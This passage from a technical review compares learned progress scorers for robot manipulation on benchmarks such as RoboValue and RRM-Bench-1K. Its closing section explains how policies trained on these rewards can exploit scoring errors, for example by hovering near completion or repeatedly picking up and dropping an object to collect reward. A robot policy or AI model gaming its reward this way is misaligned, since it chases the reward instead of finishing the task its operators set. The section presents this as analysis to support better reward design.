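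The defence holds when a scorer fails the test, because a score that rises while blocks leave the dustpan is wrong, however strange the video looks. Passing is weaker evidence that a scorer tracks progress. Every frame in the second half has already appeared in the first, so a scorer with access to the earlier frames could match the repeated frames and lower its score without measuring progress on the task. Robometer's training also included partly reversed videos, and RynnValue's included shuffled frames with signed time differences, so the test resembles their training.

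The review by Liang and colleagues gives test sets only partial credit for setbacks made by reversing frames. Robometer's results support that caution. Its score on the reverse half of RoboValue works out at about 93, but the progress it estimated rarely fell at the real mistakes that Qin and colleagues recorded.

### One changed detail in the instruction

A successful video of one task should not earn full credit for a slightly different task. To test this, Liu and colleagues keep the video fixed and score it under five instructions. One is correct, and each of the others changes the object, the action, the placement or a constraint. For a video in which a robot hangs up three mugs, the instructions are:

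| What changes | Instruction for the same video |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Hang all three mugs on the rack |
| Object | Hang all three plates on the rack |
| Action | Stand the mugs upright on the table |
| Placement | Place the mugs beside the rack |
| Constraint | Hang exactly two mugs and leave one on the table |

For each instruction *l*, the test calculates the gain Δ(*l*), the average rise in score between the first and last 2 per cent of the video. The scorer passes if the correct instruction has a strictly larger gain than all four others:

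$$\Delta(l_{\text{correct}})>\max\bigl(\Delta(l_{\text{object}}),\Delta(l_{\text{action}}),\Delta(l_{\text{placement}}),\Delta(l_{\text{constraint}})\bigr)$$

Random gains would pass one time in five, and the random reference scored 21.5 per cent. A constant score and the elapsed-time baseline both score 0, because each gives five equal gains.

Each of RoboReward's relabelled instructions has its own grade, but here the scorer has to recognise all four mismatches in the same video. The table shows how often the correct instruction beat each alternative and how often it beat all four.

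| Scorer | Object | Action | Placement | Constraint | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | 80.8% | 95.4% | 88.2% | 99.3% | 69.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.0% | 89.8% | 87.7% | 86.1% | 52.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.2% | 94.1% | 86.9% | 90.6% | 46.7% |
| Robometer | 54.3% | 84.8% | 71.0% | 72.2% | 29.3% |
| LIV | 41.9% | 41.1% | 46.0% | 44.9% | 6.2% |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 8B (preview) | 8.7% | 20.5% | 10.2% | 14.1% | 1.2% |

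Flora's 69.5 per cent, achieved without a demonstration, is the best result overall. Liu and colleagues link this result to Flora's training on partial outcomes and separate task steps. LIV did worse than random scores. In simulation, it passed on two-thirds of the mug videos and some of the box-packing videos, but on none from the other eleven tasks.

The four strongest scorers in the table did worst when the instruction named the wrong object. This is surprising because many of the substituted objects, such as the plates, are not in the scene. Robometer preferred the correct object only slightly more often than chance. It did much better against instructions for different tasks, scoring the correct instruction above all of them in 82 per cent of videos. A scorer can therefore reject an unrelated task but still give credit for the right movement with the wrong object.

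Robo-Dopamine failed mostly by not responding to the change in instruction. In more than half of the comparisons, its gain was exactly the same under both instructions. It also receives images from a successful demonstration, and it seems to measure resemblance to that demonstration, with little effect from the instruction. Its success-failure separation was still 86.4, because successful attempts at the demonstrated task resemble the demonstration more closely than failed ones do.

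At least one of the alternative instructions may also be correct. For setting a table, the correct instruction allows any order, while the altered one requires the order plate, bowl, fork, knife. The benchmark lists the task's steps in that same order. If the recordings follow it, the video satisfies both instructions, and a scorer that rightly gave them equal gains would fail. One task out of 27 hardly affects the ranking, but a perfect result would depend partly on luck.

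### Three ways to go on after a mistake

RoboValue's recovery test uses trajectories that begin with the same mistake and then diverge. In the tea-set task, the robot drops the teapot's lid on the way to the pot. In one recording, it leaves the lid and moves on to the tea canister. In another, it picks up the lid and puts it on the pot. In the third, it picks up the lid but drops it again, then moves on.

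Human annotators marked the stages of each recording. The table gives the change in score that Liu and colleagues expect in each stage.

| What the robot does | During the mistake | While the error continues | During the recovery attempt | Once the outcome is visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the error uncorrected | Fall | No overall rise | – | – |
| Recovers | Fall | – | Rise | Rise |
| Tries to recover and fails | Fall | – | Rise | Fall |

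The stage after a failed recovery ends before the next subtask begins, so genuine progress on the canister does not count against the scorer.

To decide whether a score rises or falls within a stage, the test compares every earlier sample with every later one:

$$D=\frac{\sum_{i<j}w_iw_j(v_j-v_i)}{\sum_{i<j}w_iw_j\lvert v_j-v_i\rvert}$$

Here *v* is the score and *w* is the length of time a sample represents. *D* is 1 if the score never falls, −1 if it never rises, and 0 if it stays constant. With equal weights, scores of 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 give *D* = −0.8/1.0 = −0.8, which is still negative despite the small rise at the end. Only the sign of *D* counts, so a score that falls by one-thousandth passes just as one that falls to zero does.

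A scorer gets credit for a recording only if every stage has the right sign. Random signs would pass one in four recordings with an uncorrected error and one in eight of each of the other two kinds, for an average of 16.7 per cent. The random reference got 16.8 per cent. A constant score and the elapsed-time baseline never fall, so both get 0.

| Scorer | Uncorrected error | Successful recovery | Failed recovery | Average |
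|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 8B (preview), one demonstration | 27.5% | 50.3% | 38.4% | 38.8% |
| RoboFAC-7B | 39.7% | 25.5% | 36.2% | 33.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 23.4% | 42.7% | 31.5% | 32.5% |
| Flora | 17.1% | 36.2% | 26.2% | 26.5% |
| Robometer | 24.8% | 29.8% | 19.9% | 24.8% |
| LIV | 30.3% | 10.8% | 31.6% | 24.3% |
| TOPReward-32B | 11.0% | 24.1% | 12.8% | 16.0% |

The best average is only about 39 per cent, partly because a recording fails if the score is wrong in any one stage. In recordings where the robot recovered successfully, Robo-Dopamine's score moved correctly 69, 74 and 85 per cent of the time in the three stages. If the stages were independent, it would get all three right in 43 per cent of those recordings. It did so in 50 per cent, so requiring all three to be right explains much of the gap between the results for individual stages and the final figure.

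Robo-Dopamine also performed poorly on some individual stages. After an uncorrected error, its score still rose overall in 61 per cent of recordings. After a failed recovery, it fell in only 49 per cent. In one published example, the score dipped briefly when the recovery failed, then climbed again although the error remained. The score seems to respond more reliably to the robot's corrective movements than to whether those movements work.

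One of the test's requirements is debatable. The score must rise during a recovery attempt that later fails, on the grounds that corrective actions can improve the situation before the outcome is visible. That makes sense when the robot lifts the lid and drops it again. In other recordings, though, the robot never picks the object up. By Nie and colleagues' definition, an empty grasp makes no progress, so a flat score would be correct there but would fail the test.

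The first stage avoids this dispute and allows a direct comparison with reversed video. GPT-6.1 Sol had a Cycle-VOC of 96.2, but its score fell during the initial mistake in only 54 to 66 per cent of recordings, depending on what followed. Robometer had a Cycle-VOC of 89.4, and its score fell in 49 to 57 per cent, close to chance. A dropped lid briefly changes a small part of the picture, while reversed playback gradually undoes everything the robot has done.

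RoboFAC-7B came second but is not a good measure of progress, as its ordinary VOC was 20.4. Its score often falls, which helps when the score should fall. In one recording, its score fell near the real mistake, but it fell further earlier, when nothing had gone wrong. Even LIV did better than random scores here.

A separate test checks timing by measuring how far the start of the score's largest drop is from the real mistake, as a share of the video's length. Flora had the smallest average error, at 25.5 per cent, compared with 32.2 per cent for random scores. In a one-minute video, Flora's average error would be about 15 seconds, either early or late.

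### Ties between coarse scores

RoboReward's success-failure separation is 28.1 for the smaller model and 31.3 for the larger one, both well below the 52.3 that random scores achieve. This measure counts every tie as an error, so the low values don't necessarily mean that RoboReward prefers failures.

With only five grades, ties are common. If grades were drawn uniformly at random, one pair in five would tie and the success would score higher in two out of five, for a separation of 40. If a model gives most attempts the same grade, separation can approach 0 even if no failure scores above a success. Each version of RoboReward scored exactly 0 on four of the 13 simulated tasks.

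A common alternative counts a tie as half a correct pair. Liu and colleagues do not report how many pairs tied, but if all the remaining pairs were ties, the larger model's separation would rise to 31.3 + 68.7/2, or about 66, and the smaller model's to 64. These are upper limits, because any pairs in the wrong order would lower them. Ties can therefore explain why RoboReward falls below random scores, but not why it falls below Robometer's 81.3.

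These ties are avoidable even with only five grades. A 5 requires a finished task, so every failed attempt should get a 4 or less and score below every success. The failures in RoboValue are hard to grade because the robot often does everything except one step, such as putting the last of four pens in a holder. A tie means that the model either gave a failed attempt a 5 or gave a success less than a 5.

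In the test with changed instructions, the published tie rates show how often a model tied rather than chose wrongly, which the strict rule can hide. With a changed object, the smaller RoboReward model favoured the correct instruction in 40.2 per cent of comparisons, tied in 55.2 per cent and favoured the wrong object in less than 5 per cent. When it did not tie, it was right about nine times in ten, although these may have been the easier cases. Robometer never tied and was right 54.3 per cent of the time.

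The recovery test penalizes coarse scores even more, because a grade that stays the same during a mistake does not count as a fall. RoboReward's grade fell during only about one in ten initial mistakes, and the two versions passed 3.1 and 2.6 per cent of the recordings. A constant grade can be reasonable if a slip loses less than one full step of progress on the scale, but it gives no warning to a robot that must detect a dropped object immediately.

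## RRM-Bench-1K and failures by real robot policies

Human operators staged the mistakes in RoboValue. Collections of mistakes made by robots running learned policies are rare. *Rollout then Recycle* (2026) cites a comparison of eight real-robot benchmarks, none of which had released its test runs as a labelled collection, and adds 3,718 labelled episodes. However, its recordings of successes stop at completion, while its recordings of failures run until the operator intervenes, so a scorer could partly guess the outcome from how a video ends.

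In November 2026, Liang and colleagues published RRM-Bench-1K with their review of scoring methods. The benchmark has 1,117 videos of learned policies attempting 52 tasks on five types of robot. The recordings come from a platform that Yakefu, Xie and colleagues built (*RoboChallenge*, 2025) so that research groups could test their policies on its robots over the internet. On the platform's first 30 tasks, five policies succeeded in an average of 22 per cent of attempts. The strongest policy failed all ten attempts to wipe a stained table and throw away the tissue, but it earned 46 of 100 points for the parts it completed.

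The platform awards points for each completed stage and subtracts half a point for each retry, so a clumsy success can score lower than a neat attempt that fails at the last step. Liang and colleagues made separate labels for task progress.

### Labels that can fall

For each task, Liang and colleagues listed the required units, such as an object and its destination, and a rule for when each unit keeps its credit. A placement loses its credit if the robot undoes it, but a required action keeps its credit after the robot moves on. Annotators marked completions, failed attempts and losses in each recording, with models proposing some of the events. A program turned these marks into a progress label for every moment.

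The program also gives temporary credit during an attempt and withdraws it if the attempt fails. If a robot carries a book to a shelf and misses, the label rises and then drops back. About half the drops in the labels come at the end of a failed attempt, and some of these depend on the labelling rule more than on any physical loss. Giving no credit until the book stands on the shelf is also a defensible way to measure progress, but a scorer that did this would miss both the rise and the drop.

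The 1,117 videos include several camera views of the same attempt and versions with a narrower instruction. Liang and colleagues describe 73 attempts as more than a third of the total, so the videos must come from fewer than 220 attempts. Small differences between scorers are therefore less reliable than they would be with 1,117 independent attempts.

### Four contrasts

Most attempts contain none of the cases that best separate progress from its usual signs, so the researchers selected recordings for four contrasts:

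- *Motion without effect*: the robot makes the right movement, but nothing comes of it. In one recording, it goes through the motion of watering a plant without watering it.
- *Wrong object or destination*: the robot handles an object competently but violates the instruction. In one sorting task, it releases a product into the wrong basket.
- *Lost achievement*: the robot completes part of the task and later undoes it. In one recording, it puts a book on a shelf and then knocks the shelf over.
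- *Hidden decisive view*: the camera doesn't show what determines the outcome. When a robot puts a bottle opener in a drawer, the front camera shows every step, but the wrist camera sees only the front of the drawer.

In the first two cases, a good scorer should rank the failed attempt below one that achieves the required result. In the third, its score should drop when the shelf falls. In the fourth, it should mark the result as undetermined, or at least report lower confidence.

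Published curves for nine scorers show how these cases can mislead them. After the failed watering, the scores from Claude Opus 5.5 and five others held steady or rose. When the product landed in the wrong basket, Claude Opus 5.5's score rose to full progress, and only VLAC-Cut, a 30-billion-parameter model trained on recordings with failures and recoveries, ended near zero. These are selected examples, so the results for the whole benchmark matter more.

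### Scoring rises and falls

The main test checks whether a score moves in the right direction from one second to the next. It adapts a test from *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), whose benchmark, RoboPulse++, has 2,244 stretches of video in which people marked progress as rising or falling. Liang and colleagues instead test scorers on every one-second step where their progress label changes. There are 17,381 such steps, and the label decreases in 1,702 of them. An unchanged score counts as a miss.

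For falling steps, the measures are

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{falls correctly predicted}}{\text{all falls predicted}},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{falls correctly predicted}}{\text{all falls in the labels}}$$

$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Suppose progress rises on 90 of 100 steps and falls on the other 10. A scorer predicts eight falls, four of them correctly. For falling steps, its precision is 0.5, its recall is 0.4, and its F1 is 0.44. The same formulas give an F1 for rising steps, and Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores.

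A scorer that always predicts a rise is right on 90 of the 100 steps but misses all 10 falling steps, the only ones that test whether it can recognise lost progress. Its rising F1 is 0.95 and its falling F1 is 0, for a Macro-F1 of 0.47. The real benchmark has almost the same proportions, and on it this rule has a higher Macro-F1 than half of the 18 specialised scorers tested with one camera.

A falling F1 above zero doesn't require much skill. A scorer that always predicted a fall would find every fall, with a precision of about 0.10, and get a falling F1 of 0.18. Five of the 18 specialised scorers do worse.

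### Rising with time and noticing losses

Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators: 19 specialised scorers, seven general vision-language models, and Jev 1.14, which returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers. The table shows eight of these evaluators and the elapsed-time baseline. The general models in the table received all the frames of a video in order and gave a completion percentage for each frame.

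VOC here is a Pearson correlation averaged over successful attempts, so these figures are not directly comparable with RoboValue's. Kendall's τ<sub>a</sub> again measures how well the final scores rank attempts at the same task.

| Scorer | VOC | Kendall's τ<sub>a</sub> | Falling precision | Falling recall | Falling F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed-time baseline | 1.000 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 |
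| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.646 | 0.697 | 0.237 | 0.354 |
| Flora | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.172 | 0.472 | 0.252 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.736 | 0.244 | 0.366 |
| Robometer | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.181 | 0.263 | 0.214 |
| PRIMO-R1 | 0.828 | 0.285 | 0.135 | 0.181 | 0.154 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.209 | 0.044 | 0.072 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.276 | 0.268 | 0.272 |
| TOPReward | 0.379 | 0.081 | 0.111 | 0.503 | 0.182 |

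The elapsed-time baseline has the highest VOC but never predicts falling progress. Among the trained models, RoboReward 4B comes closest to this pattern, with a VOC of 0.807 and a falling F1 of 0.072. It outputs one of only five grades, and the grade stays the same on 73 per cent of steps. On a successful attempt, a few increases in the grade are enough for a high VOC.

GPT-6.1 Sol has the best falling F1, at 0.366, but detects fewer than a quarter of the steps where progress falls. About three-quarters of the falls it predicts are real. Most specialised scorers instead predict falls too often. Their scores fluctuate, and the median scorer predicts a fall on a quarter of the steps where progress is rising.

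TOPReward is an extreme case. It finds half the falls, but its precision of 0.111 is barely above the 0.098 expected from random guessing. On RoboValue, a larger version's scores mostly kept rising, even when the video ran backwards. The RRM-Bench-1K test used an 8-billion-parameter model and the implementation from the Robometer study, where TOPReward also had a low VOC. The same method can therefore appear to track elapsed time in one test and produce near-random scores in another.

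Across the 18 specialised scorers, VOC and falling F1 are only weakly related, with a Spearman correlation of 0.38. When two of these scorers are compared, the one with the higher VOC has the lower falling F1 about a third of the time. The correlation is higher for the seven general models, at 0.71, but seven models are too few to support a firm conclusion.

These scores depend on how researchers label the falls. Robometer's falling F1 was 0.50 on RoboPulse++ and 0.214 here. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* smooths most scores over five frames and leaves out the steps at the edges of each marked stretch, where the direction is often unclear. Liang and colleagues do neither, and many of their falls are brief. The recordings also differ, so the gap doesn't measure how much each choice matters.

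### Picking the best attempt

The final scores are more reliable than the second-by-second changes. For the 28 tasks in which some attempts got further than others, Liang and colleagues checked how often the attempt with the highest final score was also the most complete. This was true in 85 per cent of tasks for GPT-6.1 Sol, 82 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra, and 75 per cent for both Jev 1.14 and Flora. Choosing an attempt at random would pick the most complete one in 44 per cent of tasks, and TOPReward did slightly worse than that, at 38 per cent.

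They also ranked all attempts by final score and kept the top tenth. Every attempt that Robometer kept was a complete success, as were 93 per cent of those RoboReward kept. A random selection would contain 47 per cent complete successes. RoboReward can thus filter recordings very well even though it detects almost no falls. A filter needs only the highest grades to be right, so the ties among lower grades that lowered RoboReward's results so much on RoboValue do no harm here.

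### False credit for near-misses

Liang and colleagues tested for false credit on 34 failed attempts in which the robot moved without effect or violated an instruction. They counted it as false credit when a scorer's final score for a failed attempt reached the median for complete successes at the same task.

| Scorer | Failed attempts given false credit |
|---|---|
| Flora | 3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6% |
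| Robometer, GPT-5.6 Terra | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Jev 1.14 | 12% |
| VLAC-Cut | 50% |
| TOPReward, Robo-Dopamine 3B | 56% |
| VLAC 8B | 72% |

By definition, about half of the complete successes score at or above the median for complete successes. A score unrelated to the outcome would therefore give false credit about half the time, so VLAC-Cut, TOPReward and Robo-Dopamine 3B did no better on these attempts than a random final score. The elapsed-time baseline would give false credit every time.

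With only 34 attempts, Flora's 3 per cent is one mistake and Robometer's 9 per cent is three. A different selection of attempts could easily reorder the best scorers, but it could not easily close the gap between them and the worst.

VLAC-Cut has the best falling F1 of any specialised scorer with one camera, yet it gives half of these failures a success-level score. A scorer can evidently detect falling progress and still miss that a task is unfinished. Tian and colleagues had already found that three reward models scored real-robot behaviour too highly when it only superficially satisfied the task.

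A related test made 322 comparisons at moments when the robot had finished a narrower instruction, such as one covering a single object, but was typically a little over halfway through the full task. A score that follows the instruction should be higher for the narrower one. General models that saw the whole sequence scored the narrower instruction higher in 68 to 90 per cent of comparisons, while the four versions of Robo-Dopamine did so in 29 to 38 per cent. This fits Robo-Dopamine's results on RoboValue, where changing the instruction often left its score exactly the same.

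### Why drops are easier to notice

To find out which losses the scorers notice, Liang and colleagues sorted the 1,702 falls by cause.

| Cause of the fall | Steps |
|---|---|
| A failed attempt ends | 863 |
| The robot drops an object or fails to release it properly | 704 |
| The robot loses an earlier achievement | 66 |
| The robot puts an object in the wrong place | 54 |
| An action ends without its effect | 15 |

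They then compared each scorer's recall for a given cause with the share of all steps on which it predicts a fall. This is necessary because a scorer that predicts falls at random on 30 per cent of steps would find about 30 per cent of the falls from every cause.

All seven general models detected drops and release failures at rates 10 to 36 percentage points above their overall rate of predicting falls. For wrong placements, no model exceeded its overall rate by more than 4 points. When the models were given whole sequences, they detected at most 6 per cent of wrong placements.

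The researchers' explanation is that a drop looks like a setback because the object leaves the gripper and lands somewhere it obviously shouldn't be. A wrong placement includes a clean grasp, a smooth movement and a careful release, so it looks just like progress until someone compares the destination with the instruction. The label falls because the object is in the wrong basket.

Some specialised scorers responded more to wrong placements. Robometer and VLAC 2B found these falls at rates 19 points above their overall rates, although no specialised scorer found more than half of them. The comparison uses only 54 steps, and some cameras may not have shown the destination clearly.

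Some models were better at detecting lost achievements. Robometer detected 55 per cent of them, 40 percentage points above its overall rate, and the larger preview version of Robo-Dopamine 2.0 detected 68 per cent. VLAC-Cut detected only 15 per cent and RoboReward none. But all 66 steps in this category come from seven attempts, so one unusual recording could change the percentages considerably.

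Robometer's result also differs from Qin and colleagues' finding that its score rarely dropped around retries. Robometer may detect a fallen shelf because it changes much more of the picture than a poor grip does.

### When time and progress diverge

In 131 attempts, the robot lost progress at some point or ended with the task incomplete, so elapsed time and true progress diverged. Liang and colleagues calculated how closely each evaluator's output correlated with both. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, the output correlated more closely with elapsed time than with true progress on most of these attempts.

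Robometer followed time more closely on 75 per cent of them. RoboReward, PRIMO-R1, Flora and Claude Haiku 5.5 did so on about 70 per cent, and all of these scorers had a VOC above 0.8. The figure was 39 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol and 37 to 39 per cent for the two previews of Robo-Dopamine 2.0.

These shares measure how often one correlation was higher, not by how much. The median difference between the two was at most 0.05 for every evaluator. Time and progress remain closely related even in failed attempts, because progress often rises for most of the video. The result shows that scores from many evaluators tend to follow elapsed time more closely than progress, but not that these models ignore what the robot does. Flora, for instance, rarely gives false credit at the end.

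Scores can also follow actions instead of their results. Liang and colleagues made a second set of labels that add up completed actions, including any that are later undone. On 922 steps, this total rose but true progress did not. When comparing two frames at a time, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 predicted a rise 9 to 10 percentage points more often on these steps than on steps where neither label changed.

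### The falling shelf

These measures can disagree, as in one attempt at putting books back on a shelf. The robot tries and fails three times to place a book, and the progress label rises and falls back each time. The robot also gets a book onto the shelf, but at 19.6 seconds it sweeps the book and the shelf off the table. The progress label drops to 0, while the label that only adds up completed actions ends at 0.25.

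Liang and colleagues plotted nine evaluators' scores for this attempt. When the shelf fell, five scores dropped to 0.05 or below. PRIMO-R1 and VLAC-Cut ended higher than before, and Flora stayed near 0.5. These three have a much higher VOC than Robo-Dopamine 3B, whose score dropped. Robo-Dopamine 3B has a VOC of only 0.324, partly because its scores fluctuate while the robot is making progress.

GPT-6 Luna, a general model, produced a curve with the same shape as the label's but only a third as high. Its correlation with true progress could still be high, but using a fixed threshold to decide whether a unit was complete would give the wrong answer.

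The direction test gives the shelf's fall little weight because it lasts only a second or two. Missing it lowers a scorer's result about as much as missing the brief drop in progress after a failed placement. VLAC-Cut can therefore lead the specialised scorers in falling F1 even though its score rose when the shelf fell. A test that weighted each drop by the amount of progress lost would give a different ranking, but it would also depend more on how the researchers assigned credit.

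### Pairs or sequences

The query format also affects the result. For pair queries, Liang and colleagues showed a general model two frames one second apart and asked whether the later one was closer to the goal or further from it. For sequence queries, they showed it all the video's frames in order and asked for a percentage for each.

| Model | Precision, pairs | Recall, pairs | F1, pairs | Precision, sequence | Recall, sequence | F1, sequence |
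|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.326 | 0.355 | 0.340 | 0.736 | 0.244 | 0.366 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.264 | 0.331 | 0.294 | 0.697 | 0.237 | 0.354 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.287 | 0.384 | 0.329 | 0.688 | 0.196 | 0.305 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.123 | 0.466 | 0.195 | 0.442 | 0.176 | 0.252 |

All figures in the table are for falling steps. Switching from pairs to sequences raised precision and lowered recall for all seven general models. With pairs, GPT-6.1 Sol found roughly 600 of the 1,702 falls but raised about 1,250 false alarms. With sequences, it found about 415 and raised about 150 false alarms. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* found the same shift in four earlier models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

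One explanation is that two frames can show a small movement away from the goal, but not whether it matters. A robot that backs off to get a better grip may look as if it is losing progress, while the full video shows that it soon recovers. A model that sees the whole video may ignore such movements, along with some real losses of progress.

However, the answer format also changes. The model has to choose between a rise and a fall in pair queries, but it can repeat the same percentage in sequence queries, and the general models did so on 16 to 61 per cent of steps. Every repeated percentage counts as a miss, which lowers recall for rises as well as falls. GPT-6.1 Sol's recall for rises dropped from 0.920 with pairs to 0.598 with sequences.

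Jev 1.14's results suggest that the query format matters, since its precision and recall for falls were both higher with sequences than with pairs. In sequence queries, its score is a probability-weighted average and almost never stays exactly the same. Jev 1.14 is a different kind of model, though, so this is only indirect evidence about the others.

Context can also help a scorer detect lost progress. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* compares two models on cases where progress depends on what happened earlier. Robometer, which receives several frames together, was right on 90 per cent of the steps where progress fell, while Robo-Dopamine, which compares two states, was right on 41 per cent. The models were also trained differently, so context may not explain the whole gap.

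When Gemini 3.8 Flash received shuffled frames, as in Generative Value Learning, instead of ordered ones, its recall for falls rose from 0.196 to 0.422, but its precision dropped from 0.688 to 0.167. Most of the extra falls it predicted were false. The prompts also differed, so frame order is not the only possible cause.

### When the camera misses the outcome

Over a third of the videos show only part of the evidence needed to judge the task, or none of it. For 347 of them, Liang and colleagues had a better view of the same attempt, so they could compare scores on the same steps. Macro-F1 was lower with the poorer view for 24 of 26 evaluators, by up to 0.129.

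In the drawer example, Claude Opus 5.5 gave a final progress score of 1.00 from the front view and 0.04 from the wrist view alone. The low score is understandable because the wrist view didn't show the result, but it is wrong because the robot had put the opener in the drawer. A single progress score can't show whether a task is unfinished or its result is out of view.

Twenty-two videos show no task evidence. In pair queries, six of the seven general models still predicted a rise on 55 to 99 per cent of the steps. In sequence queries, the models' scores stayed almost constant, which is more sensible, but the test counts it as wrong.

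The researchers conclude that none of the evaluators can signal missing evidence. For the general models, this is at least partly a result of the test, because the pair prompt required a choice between rise and fall, and the sequence prompt a number for every frame. The experiment doesn't show whether these models would recognise a missing view if the prompt allowed them to say so.

Extra camera views can help scorers detect lost progress. On 205 recordings with three synchronised cameras, GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 on the "falling" class in pair queries rose from 0.348 with the main view to 0.514 with all three. All four versions of Robo-Dopamine also improved with extra views, but Flora, which received them tiled into a single image, did not. Some of the losses that scorers miss are therefore not visible in the main view. But in the single-camera comparison, no evaluator's Macro-F1 exceeded 0.62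 even when the view was sufficient, so better cameras alone would not solve the problem.

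## What happens when a policy is trained on these rewards

A benchmark uses a fixed set of recordings, but a policy keeps producing new behaviour as it trains. Training makes highly rewarded behaviour more common, so if a scorer overrates one kind of failure, the policy can learn to produce it. A scoring error that affects 1 per cent of a benchmark can then affect a much larger share of the robot's behaviour.

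### Hovering at a near-miss

Suppose the reward at each step is the progress score, and an attempt lasts 50 steps unless the robot finishes earlier. A robot that holds the cup just above the shelf scores 0.9 at each of the 50 steps and earns 45. A robot that puts the cup down at step 10 ends the attempt and earns at most 10, even if every step scores 1. Discounting later rewards by 1 per cent per step changes the totals to about 35.5 and 9.6, so hovering still earns more reward.

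A score of 0.9 is reasonable for a cup just above the shelf. The problem is that the policy receives that reward again at every step it stays in that state. If the attempt continued after the task was done and the finished scene scored 1 per step, putting the cup down would yield 0.1 more reward per step than hovering. But that advantage disappears if the scorer also gives the hovering cup a 1.

The usual remedy is to reward changes in the score. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to do this without changing which policy is best. Their method, potential-based shaping, adds the following term to the existing reward for each move from state *s* to state *s′*:

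$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The potential, Φ, is any score for states, and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1, moving the cup from the table to just above the shelf gives a reward of 0.9, hovering there gives 0, and putting the cup down gives the last 0.1. With γ = 0.99, each step of hovering gives a reward of −0.009.

A progress reward has to penalize lost progress as well as reward gains. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), describes a simulated bicycle rider that learned to ride in circles because it earned a reward for moving towards the goal but lost nothing for moving away. A robot could similarly exploit a progress reward that ignores losses by repeatedly picking up the cup and dropping it.

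Over an attempt of *T* steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The starting score is the same for every policy, so if the potential is set to 0 when an attempt ends, the shaping terms add the same amount to every attempt and can't change which policy is best. A poor potential can still slow learning.

This guarantee applies to whatever reward the shaping is added to, so that reward must signal success correctly. If changes in the score are the only reward and the final score counts, then with γ = 1 the total is the final score minus the first. Training then favours whichever ending scores highest. If using the wrong shelf scores 0.95 and using the right one scores 0.9, the robot will probably learn to use the wrong shelf. A score that only follows elapsed time would give every full-length attempt the same total, so the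 robot would learn nothing from it.

Leaving out the discount factor also causes trouble. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, prove that rewarding the plain difference Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) changes the objective when later rewards are discounted. For an attempt that never ends, the discounted total is

$$-\Phi(s_0)+(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}\Phi(s_t)$$

The sum on the right again rewards the robot for staying in high-scoring states. Tan and colleagues included the discount factor and adapted their progress model to one demonstration. They then raised a policy's success rate from near zero to 95 per cent in about 150 attempts, or roughly an hour of robot time.

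They also expect a policy in training to reach states unlike any in the progress model's training data, where the score may be far too high. As an optional safeguard, they compare a progress estimate based on the starting image with one based on the goal image, and give an update little weight when the two disagree. The comparison can't help when both estimates are wrong in the same way.

### Policies trained on learned scores

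Early results with image-text similarity were poor. RL-VLM-F (Wang et al.) trained policies on seven simulated tasks, and those that used CLIP or BLIP-2 scores solved only CartPole, the easiest. Rewards learned from a generative model's comparisons did better on all seven tasks, and on six they matched or beat rewards learned from comparisons based on the simulator's own reward.

Before building RoboReward, Lee and colleagues tested which kind of learned reward trains a policy best. They used three tasks from Robomimic, a simulated manipulation benchmark, and started from a policy trained on demonstrations. They trained a vision-language model to give one of three types of reward at the end of each attempt: success or failure, progress on a continuous scale, or progress in five grades. Policies trained on either progress reward learned nearly as well as one trained on the simulator's true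 reward. Policies trained on the learned success reward did clearly worse.

The true reward in this comparison also recorded only success or failure, so a yes-or-no signal is detailed enough for these tasks. Errors in the learned version are the more likely cause of its weaker results, since a wrong verdict changes the whole reward, while a progress estimate is often only slightly off. Every reward came at the end of an attempt, so the experiment doesn't show whether tracking progress during the attempt helps.

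Lee and colleagues also trained policies with the original model and with versions of the scorer saved at different stages of its training. Scorers with a lower average error on separate test recordings tended to produce better policies (correlation 0.83). This is good evidence that accuracy matters, but the scorers were mostly versions of one model, and unrelated models can make very different mistakes even when their average error is the same.

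In monitoring, a scorer that gives every near completion a 5 and one that never gives more than a 4 have opposite effects on when a robot stops. But in training, both give a near completion the same reward as a perfect one, so neither gives the policy a reason to correct the last detail.

Lee and colleagues trained policies for two tasks on a real robot arm, using three sources of reward. Each policy trained for 6,000 steps (at least 86 attempts) and then had 20 test trials.

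| Source of reward | Toy monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward was clearly more useful than the Gemini model. The gap between RoboReward and the human rewards is less certain, since on the monkey task it was only 15 successes against 10. The two models rank in the same order on RoboRewardBench, but with only two models, that would happen half the time by chance.

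The Gemini model's published misjudgements, such as the top grade for the hovering toy, are more informative because they come from the same two tasks. A policy that earns full reward for hovering gets no additional reward for letting go. Testing near-misses on these tasks would have revealed this problem in advance.

### The same training with different scorers

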